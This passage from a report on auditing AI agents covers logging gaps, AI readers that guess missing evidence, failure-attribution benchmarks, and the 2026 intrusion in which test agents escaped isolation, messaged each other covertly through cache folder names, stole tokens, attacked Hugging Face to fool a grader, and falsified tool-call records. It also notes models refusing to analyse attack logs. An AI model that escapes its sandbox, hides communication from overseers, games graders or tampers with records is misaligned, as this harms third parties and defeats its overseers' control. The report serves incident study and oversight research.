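They conclude that the traces mostly serve developers who are debugging an agent or scoring its performance. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or what policy allowed it. Dana's case has the same gap. The agent's database account had permission to drop production tables, but Dana had asked it only to clear old test data. To determine whether her request covered `customers_v2`, a reviewer needs her exact words and some record of how the company would have interpreted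 them.

One person did all the coding for the study, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the counts aren't estimates for agents in general. A research paper on how well an agent uses a browser has little reason to describe a complaints process, and a company may have controls that it never publishes. Many of the documents in the large "partly" column did discuss authority, but without enough detail to show when a limit took effect. The study is better evidence of what developers choose to explain than of what deployed systems record.

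### Recovering what the log lost

A reviewer with an incomplete log may still have the agents' output. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that text alone can show which of several agents wrote each part. The method has to be in place before the incident, because each agent needs a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens it can choose from. The changes are too small to noticeably harm the agent's work, but they form a statistical pattern over a long enough passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, measures how well each key fits, and looks for the points where the best-fitting key changes.

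This method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent in conversations among four to six agents. The researchers then tried the harder task of identifying from a transcript which agent was responsible for a failure. They used three ways of searching the transcript and removed the agents' names in some tests.

| | Without hidden patterns | With hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Names intact | 35–54% correct | 33–54% correct |
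| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

The improvement in the second row is real, but the baseline is weak because an ordinary method has almost nothing to identify an agent from once the names are removed. Even with the hidden patterns, the method failed to identify the right agent in more than three-quarters of cases, and it found the exact step where things went wrong in only 4% to 15%. The first row may be more important for anyone who expects a full transcript to settle responsibility, because even with every name intact, the best method was right only about half the time.

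The method also requires every agent to use its key and the auditor to have the complete list. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers didn't test whether attackers could remove or forge it. Dana's reviewer would learn little from the method, because the missing information is the approver's name and Lee wrote none of the agent's text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in any surviving record.

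The same research group developed the scanner, this recovery method and the Aegis recorder, and says so openly. It tested the tools separately and has not yet fully audited a single system. The group's claim that auditable agents are within reach depends on these results, but Proposition 1 does not.

### Rules that depend on judgment

A critic could object that the questions people care about most can't be reduced to fields. Suppose DB-7 had allowed an agent to delete a production table only if a named engineer had approved the deletion and had reasonable grounds to believe that nobody needed the data. No schema could include a field that reliably records whether those grounds were reasonable. Nian and colleagues accept this limitation. They restrict their framework to structural policies, and their list of open problems includes how to check rules such as "the agent should not disclose information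 that could identify the customer".

Garg and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they expressed parts of the US medical privacy rules in formal logic. They represented subjective concepts as "uninterpreted predicates", placeholders whose meaning the logic doesn't define. Applied to the stricter version of DB-7, this approach would let software confirm that Lee approved the exact command, but a person would have to decide whether Lee had reasonable grounds.

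That person would need evidence too, such as what the approval screen said, whether Lee could open the table listing from it, and perhaps how long Lee took to decide. If nobody kept the text on the screen, a human judge's answer would be as much a guess as the software's. The objection therefore limits how much of a review a company can automate, but the company still has to record the facts a judgment would depend on.

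The objection is stronger against using the decidability rate as a target, because a company can reach 1.00 by writing only rules that are easy to check. The real DB-7 is a rule of that kind, and the deletion complied with it. Dana's company could improve the rule without using the word "reasonable" by requiring the approval screen to show the date of the table's last write and to record that Lee had seen it. Software could check whether both were done, and the date would have given Lee a reason to refuse.

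## Whether a finding is supported by the record or only guessed

Few reviewers would accept "undecidable" as the answer. The raw log has no identifier linking request 5521 to the deletion a second later, but almost any engineer would conclude that Lee had approved the deletion, and they would be right. Defenders of ordinary logs can therefore argue that missing links matter less than Proposition 1 suggests, because a capable reader can infer them from context.

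In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun and colleagues tested this argument with two language models as readers. The models often filled in the missing link correctly, but a reviewer with the same records couldn't have told which of their answers were right.

### The citation-binding experiment

The cases come from saved runs in a simulated bank, where small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked as agents. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on under the heading "Basis", using labels such as `in-3`. A fixed selection rule, which ignored whether any attack on the agent had succeeded, gave 64 usable cases from 96 candidates. Each case concerns one action and one value the agent used in it, such as an account number.

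The readers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered three questions about each case:

1. Did the value appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The third question depends on a table that binds each label to a record. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels in the agent's Basis, and m the table, so that m(b) is the record that label b names. The answer is then

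J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B},

or the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations. Each reader saw every case with the table and without it. The table added no document text, only rows matching labels to records. If a reader needed a row and didn't have it, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

In case `rcase-001`, the agent opened a bill containing the recipient's account number and then sent money to that account, giving its Basis as `in-3`. The log stores the bill under the address `act-01.result`, and a row in a table connects the two labels. Without the table, nothing in the packet establishes that `in-3` means the bill, so Sonnet's answer of `act-01.result` was a correct guess. When Sonnet had the row, the same answer was a supported finding.

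Yun and colleagues use several scores to separate these outcomes. The table shows how they apply to Sonnet's two answers and to the abstention that would have been correct without the table.

| Score | Sonnet, without the table | Sonnet, with the table | Abstaining without the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: matches the complete record | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grounded correctness: the answer that the packet justifies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
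| Supported finding: grounded, and a definite answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Justified abstention: grounded, and declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsupported assertion: claims more than the packet establishes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that scored only agreement would have given Sonnet full marks both times. Scoring only grounded correctness would also mislead, because a reader that always abstained could score well whenever evidence was missing without ever establishing anything.

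### What the readers did without the table

The table was unnecessary in 36 of the 64 cases, for instance because the agent had left out its Basis or no earlier record contained the value. The other 28 cases needed it:

| | Luna, no table | Luna, table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported findings | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Justified abstentions | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsupported assertions | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
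| of which correct | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Sonnet guessed correctly 22 times out of 26, which is the best evidence for relying on a capable reader. An engineer looking for a bug could use answers that are right 85% of the time. But the guesses were probably easy. In `rcase-001`, only one earlier record contained the account number, so a reader could assume that the agent had cited it. That assumption is wrong in four of the 28 cases, where none of the records the agent cited contained the value. A reviewer who made the assumption in those cases would report a citation that the agent never gave, and could not detect the error without the table.

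Sonnet wasn't relying only on the numbering of the labels. When Yun and colleagues replaced labels like `in-3` with random strings and withheld the table, Sonnet still made 26 unsupported assertions, 20 of them correct. Luna made 14, down from 21. Sonnet identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Its mistakes without the table were about which record a label named.

A simple program that searched for the exact value and looked up the labels handled all three questions correctly in every case, abstaining where it should. The program applied the same rules as the scoring, which partly explains its perfect score, but the result still shows that this part of a review doesn't need a language model.

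The readers still made mistakes with the full table. Each got the third question wrong in 15 of the 64 cases with the original labels. Including the versions with random labels, the readers gave 58 wrong answers from packets that included a table. In 26, the reader included a record that didn't belong, and in 21 it abstained although it had enough evidence. A company that preserves the bindings therefore still has to check how an AI reader uses them.

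Luna also gave a definite answer to the first question in nine cases without the table and ten with it. The correct answer was always to abstain, because the packets never included the user's request. Some rows in the table gave the address of the request, but not its text.

The experiment covers only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each reader answered once per condition. When each task counts equally, the table raised grounded correctness by 31.5 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 14.9 to 51.0) and 14.4 points for Luna (95% interval 0.3 to 30.0). Yun and colleagues call these intervals exploratory. They deliberately removed the tables, so the results don't indicate how often real logs lack them. Both readers ran with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasoned first might abstain more often. No human investigators took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people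 would guess less.

### Why agreement between readers isn't enough

If a company has a second model check the first, agreement between them doesn't establish that the record supports a finding. Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases without the table and in none with it.

The overall rate of agreement was just as uninformative. With the original labels, the readers' answers to the third question matched in 41 of 64 cases without the table and 44 with it, while Sonnet's grounded answers rose from 26 to 49 and Luna's from 38 to 49.

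A second reader can catch a misread line or an overlooked record, but can't supply a link in the evidence that neither reader was given. Two engineers with the raw log would agree that Lee approved the deletion. But the log would look the same if Lee had approved another agent's request at 09:16:47 and a fault in the gateway had let the deletion through a second later, so their agreement doesn't rule that out. Getting the gateway's own records would help more than asking a third engineer to read the log.

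### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Reviewers often want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step, not only which record an agent cited. Researchers call attempts to determine this with software "automated failure attribution."

The first widely used test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, each marked with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the benchmark's three original methods, which gave a model the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Even the frontier models of the time were poor at locating the decisive step.

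Newer models are better at finding the step that caused a failure, but they still miss it in about half of short runs and most long ones. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on the Who&When dataset, where short runs average nine steps and long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
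|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

One agent may act many times in a run, so a model can name the right agent but blame the wrong action. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. The differences between the models above are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, and if so, a single run would change a score by 3.6 points.

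Models may also have useful information that they don't put into their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On short runs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the classifier had learned from labelled failures. A reviewer would also need access to the model's internals to use this method.

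Some of the errors come from incomplete records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs provided, because these include each agent's outputs but not its inputs. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs and complete inputs. Their best method for analyzing a saved trace found the right step 30% of the time with the full trace and 17% with the outputs alone, and the responsible agent 66% and 54% of the time. When the method could also rerun the system to test hypotheses, accuracy on steps rose to 33%. The models they used are older than those in the table above, but the comparison supports keeping context snapshots whichever model is used to analyze them.

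A trained system can look far more accurate on errors that researchers planted than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the records of a failed run by their wording. It found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. The natural failures were also harder because there were fewer examples to learn from and each run had about 27 steps to choose between, compared with about six records in the planted set. A company that saw only the 90.9% figure would still expect far too much from the tool in a real incident.

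RecordRoute also offers a small reason not to give a reader the whole trace. After the system chose a record, a second classifier identified the type of error. With the same choices of agent and step, the system got the agent, step and error type all right in 77.5% of planted cases when this classifier read only the chosen record, and in 69.3% when it read the whole trace. The rest of the trace contained later consequences of the error, which could confuse the diagnosis.

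These scores also depend on how the decisive step is defined. Who&When defines it as the earliest error that led to the failure, which in the deleted-table case would probably be the agent's decision to drop the table. TraceElephant defines it as the point where the failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, that component is responsible, so the decisive step could be Lee's approval. The same events can therefore be blamed on different parties depending on the definition, and logs can't show which definition is fairer.

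The people who labelled TraceElephant had full traces and a shared definition, but their first independent judgments still differed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model's verdict on the decisive step is therefore best treated as a suggestion about where to look first.

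### Reconstructing an attack from scattered evidence

When an intruder breaks into a company's systems, the investigator has to recover the whole sequence of events. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this from security logs. Its 69 cases came from 23 sets of attack logs, each prepared in three versions, one with only the relevant evidence, one with added noise and one with a wider selection of raw records. The model had up to 15 turns to search for evidence, and each search returned at most 32 records. It then submitted an ordered list of the attacker's steps, with the evidence for each.

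The evaluators recorded the first thing that went wrong with each of the 849 steps in the reference answers. GPT-5.5 did best of the six model configurations, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, did worst.

| First problem with the step | GPT-5.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| The model never found the evidence | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| It found the evidence but cited none of it | 5.8% | 43.6% |
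| It cited only part of what it had found | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| It cited everything it had found but put the step out of order | 30.6% | 18.0% |
| No problem | 39.6% | 11.5% |

Llama 4 Scout's errors came mostly from losing evidence it had already found, while GPT-5.5's came mostly from ordering. On chains of 16 or more steps, GPT-5.5 got 32.3% right.

The scoring behind the 39.6% is harsher than it looks, because one misplaced step can make its neighbours count as failures too. In one case, GPT-5.5 found all nine pieces of evidence and cited each once, but it placed a password-spraying attack, in which an intruder tries common passwords on many accounts, third instead of fifth. Of the 36 pairs of steps, 34 were still in the right order, but three of the nine steps counted as failures.

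GPT-5.5 put two suspicious sign-ins after the password attack, while the reference has them before it. This mistake would matter in an incident report. A reader could easily accept the model's order because it makes a more natural story, in which the intruder guesses a password and then signs in. Liu and colleagues don't establish why the model changed the order. The software's own check required evidence for every step, and it passed the model's version because every step had some.

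Retrieving more records didn't reliably help. In a test with another model, GLM-5.2, Liu and colleagues doubled the number of records per search from 32 to 64. The share of reference steps for which the model found evidence rose from 73.6% to 84.7%, but the share of relevant evidence it found but left out of its answer also rose, from 11.6% to 21.4%.

They also gave five models a short description of each attack with no evidence. Four of the five submitted no chain in any of the 15 cases. Yun and colleagues' readers guessed much more freely when only one link was missing. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model may guess more when the record is nearly complete than when it is empty.

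DiagChain is limited in that each model attempted each case once and the 69 cases are variants of 23 sources. One author checked all the reference answers, and nobody else checked them independently. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. In *CyberClear*, Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that advanced systems still struggle on a larger set of 450 cases in which the agent starts without any clue about the attack.

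### What to attach to a finding

Yun and colleagues recommend storing each AI-assisted finding with the case and action it concerns, the records the reader received, and the exact records the finding relies on. A reviewer can then check separately whether the value appears in an earlier record and whether a recorded binding connects the citation to that record. Their method distinguishes between a citation that names a matching record, a citation that names no matching record, a missing citation field, and evidence too incomplete to decide. If the last three were all reported as "no source found", a reader couldn't tell whether the agent cited nothing or the company lost the table that held the evidence.

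For the deleted table, a reviewer who had only the raw log and the reasoning trace might report:

| Finding | Evidence attached | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The database dropped `customers_v2` at 09:16:48 | The database's log line | Supported |
| Lee approved that command | Request 5521 and the deletion, one second apart, with no shared identifier | Unresolved, but likely |
| The agent resubmitted the same command after the denial | The gateway's two lines, without the SQL statements | Unresolved |
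| The agent gave the runbook as its reason | The reasoning trace | Supported as the agent's statement, not as the cause |

"Unresolved, but likely" goes a little further than Yun and colleagues' categories. It lets a reviewer report a reasonable inference without presenting it as a fact. The engineers could start redesigning the approval screen based on such a finding, but Lee's managers shouldn't discipline anyone because of it.

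The reviewer should also record which version of the evidence each finding used. If the company later produced the linked records of the retry and the approval, the second and third findings would become supported even if their wording stayed the same. With the version recorded, anyone who had acted on the earlier report could see that the reviewer had inferred Lee's approval from a one-second gap.

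## What investigators could reconstruct after the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left about 20 million entries in a single cache, compared with eight log lines in the deleted-table case. Investigators had to deal with missing records, uncertain timing and AI models that read the logs unreliably, all at once. Three groups investigated, each with different records: OpenAI, Hugging Face, and outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI.

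### The intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later counted 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved.

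Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages for one another in folder names in Artifactory's cache. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these tokens and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

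Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

### Two records that nobody designed as evidence

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it.

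OpenAI copied the Artifactory cache on 20 July, and investigators used this copy as one of their sources. About 1.2 million of its 20 million entries began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit into folder names. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They examined the remaining entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, although most of these entries seemed related to cheating.

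The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

The messages and the transcripts were hard to interpret without each other. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The investigators learned from the transcript that the agent had been told to exploit a bug whose output no other part of the program used, so the bug could never reveal the flag. A transcript contains only one agent's side of an exchange, but the investigators could follow work from one agent to the next by matching messages to the actions that wrote and read them. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

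The cache supports the argument for logging everything, since nobody had kept it as a record of conversations, but it survived partly by luck. On 6 July, after an earlier compromise, OpenAI had switched to an empty installation of Artifactory, which wiped the messages on a previous board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old installation's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. For the period between 26 June and 6 July, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

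### How the reasoning changed the explanation

Hugging Face concluded that the agents' activity was an attempt to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face, because they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of the board's creation. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

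Hugging Face would have struggled to learn the agents' purpose from its own servers, because a download looks much the same whether an agent wants answers or information about a grader. This is the clearest example from the incident of trace visibility changing a finding. The motives the agents stated may not have been their real ones, but their behavior fits what they wrote, since they had the flags and still spent days on ways to fool the grader. Their reasons varied, however, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions.

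The reasoning can also help reviewers judge whether an agent made an honest mistake. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A reviewer with only server logs might have wondered whether that agent had misunderstood its limits.

OpenAI's timeline puts the first message written by creating a folder at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. According to the transcript of the agent that started the board, it had discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before posting that message, and had made several test entries. The 16:01 record may be one of those tests. If so, the server log correctly recorded a new folder, but only the transcript could show that the agent wasn't yet sending a message.

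### Rebuilding the time of each action

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't feasibly reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing power. Without those times, it would have been hard to establish whether one agent stole a token before or after another agent used it.

Wijk and colleagues estimated when each step happened from clues in the text, such as the output of a command that prints the date or a web page stamped with the current time. They treated these times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. Suppose the text shows 10:00 and later 10:20, with 40 steps in between. The method puts the tenth step at 10:05, but if the first step was a download that took 15 minutes, the tenth step came after 10:15.

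To test the method, they hid one known time and estimated it from others nearby. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden one usually had close neighbours.

OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read directly from transcripts were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. OpenAI's published timeline gives some further support:

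| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face tokens, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The agreement isn't fully independent, because the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. The accounts also differ on the first event, where OpenAI counts 14 tokens and Wijk and colleagues mention two. Errors of a few minutes matter little in a five-day history, but they would make it impossible to tell whether Lee's approval came before the deletion.

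### Measuring what was missing

The investigators could measure how much the transcripts had missed by checking them against the message board, because Artifactory had stored its messages separately. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent, but not to a particular action, and failed to trace one at all. In most of the six cases, the transcript ended before the message appeared or a container reset had erased the relevant part. A reset returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory. One agent came back to find messages on the board that it had written but had no memory of sending. (The report's itemised list has seven such cases, perhaps because it counts one message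 twice.)

From these results, the investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of it. A separate calculation suggested that resets had wiped 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the result, but OpenAI redacted part of the method.

With a sample of 100, a result of 93 is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%, even if there were no search errors. The estimate also covers only the main board. Agents left messages in other parts of Artifactory and exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues thought this was consistent with what they had seen but didn't check it carefully.

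Even so, few incident reports include a measurement of their own gaps. The test needed only two records of the same activity, kept by different software, and did not require access to the model.

### The first sample missed most of the attack

The 90% figure applies to the transcripts available on the third visit. On the first visit, Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts, along with the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day.

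OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show a reviewer how much is missing. On their second visit, the investigators sampled messages to check. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three. OpenAI later found the senders of six of the 15. It then ran a larger test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

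For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The selection rule was much simpler, covering the ExploitGym runs by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcripts contained the address of the main message board. An outsider can understand and test that rule, whereas a search for signs of intrusion depends more on what the searcher already suspects.

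After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the wider set, they could identify which agents had written and read each message, and so piece together projects involving hundreds of agents. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

### Whether the agents had altered the record

In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had created some false records of tool calls as experiments. Hash chains wouldn't have exposed these records, because they were false from the start.

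Wijk and colleagues think that large-scale alteration of transcripts was unlikely. Every successful case they found was a small and obvious test. They found no cases of intermediate severity, which they would have expected if some agents had gone on to conceal a lot of real activity. They also saw no messages announcing successful large-scale alteration, although they didn't search for them thoroughly. When agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they were always trying to fool the automated grader, not people.

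These arguments are reasonable, but they all depend on not having found something. A completely successful alteration might leave no sign in a transcript, and the first search for deception had missed even the simple tests. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that ran the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators therefore wouldn't rule out that the transcripts or the board had been altered.

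OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements might be true if OpenAI was referring to other logs or to attempts during training, but neither account resolves the difference. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both accounts came out on 26 August.

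### AI analysts and their mistakes

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

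Some of the errors they caught were serious. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six of them were genuine.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The first analyst didn't spell out that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had given the attacker approval.

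GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it lied in its analysis, though they didn't notice it doing so. Using a model from another company would have removed that conflict of interest, but it wouldn't have prevented ordinary mistakes.

The main findings depend on these analysts to different degrees. The number of messages comes from simple text patterns that a person can inspect, although AI agents wrote many of the patterns. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a model's judgment about which agents were attacking, so it is an estimate. Claims that the agents rarely did something, such as reason about how to evade human reviewers, are the most vulnerable to the analysts' mistakes, because a missed case would make the behaviour look rarer than it was.

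The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and withdrawn it from research use. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out reruns that might have shown, for example, whether agents with solvable tasks would have joined the attack as readily.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response.

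The investigators also couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still share a cause, and a review of the wider pattern would have looked for one.

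OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the passages where they were unsure of the meaning. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, and the exact words matter when judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

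The limits on access also left some links unconfirmed. Wijk and colleagues say the agent that found the Hugging Face tokens was likely following another agent's assignment, because its reasoning mentions reporting back to that agent. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and couldn't return to the records to confirm it.

A critic could fairly object that the company under review chose the period, supplied the data, edited the result and provided the AI analyst. The investigators might also have softened their conclusions to be invited back. They admit they knew that a harsh process could discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction.

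In their defence, the investigators stand by their substantive claims and note that they took no payment apart from the credits. They also state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A stronger reply to the objection is that they warned in their second draft that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI confirmed this with its own test and invited them back to examine a much fuller set. The terms therefore did allow them to find and report an embarrassing gap. The objection is stronger on subjects the terms excluded, where the public has mainly OpenAI's account.

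### The warnings OpenAI had recorded

OpenAI could see much more than its visitors could, including network logs, training runs from earlier months and the state of its own servers. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. OpenAI's report dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, and describes several warnings before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
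|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | Took it offline, blocked the known flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
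| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Investigated, stopped ExploitGym and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff who investigated the June alert had identified the message board two weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights. Better logs would probably not have changed their decision. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of agents communicating with one another. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

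OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after it knew what to look for, and on-call staff would still have had to act on the alert.

The report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI is reviewing its processes separately, and the outside investigators had no mandate to ask. Outsiders therefore know less about this than about why hundreds of agents joined the attack.

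### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had the records of the systems under attack. It recovered about 17,600 actions and, according to Dubach, arranged them into roughly 6,280 groups. From these it could establish which servers the agents had entered, which credentials they had taken and which requests its defences had blocked. It found no unauthorised changes in its published software and no bulk copying of its databases from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that data could still have left the company, and OpenAI's report describes agents downloading four private code repositories.

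Hugging Face also needed an AI model to analyse the logs, but Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at first, until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without its cyber filters. A company that may have to investigate an attack should probably make sure beforehand that it has a model that will analyse such logs.

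Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't name OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

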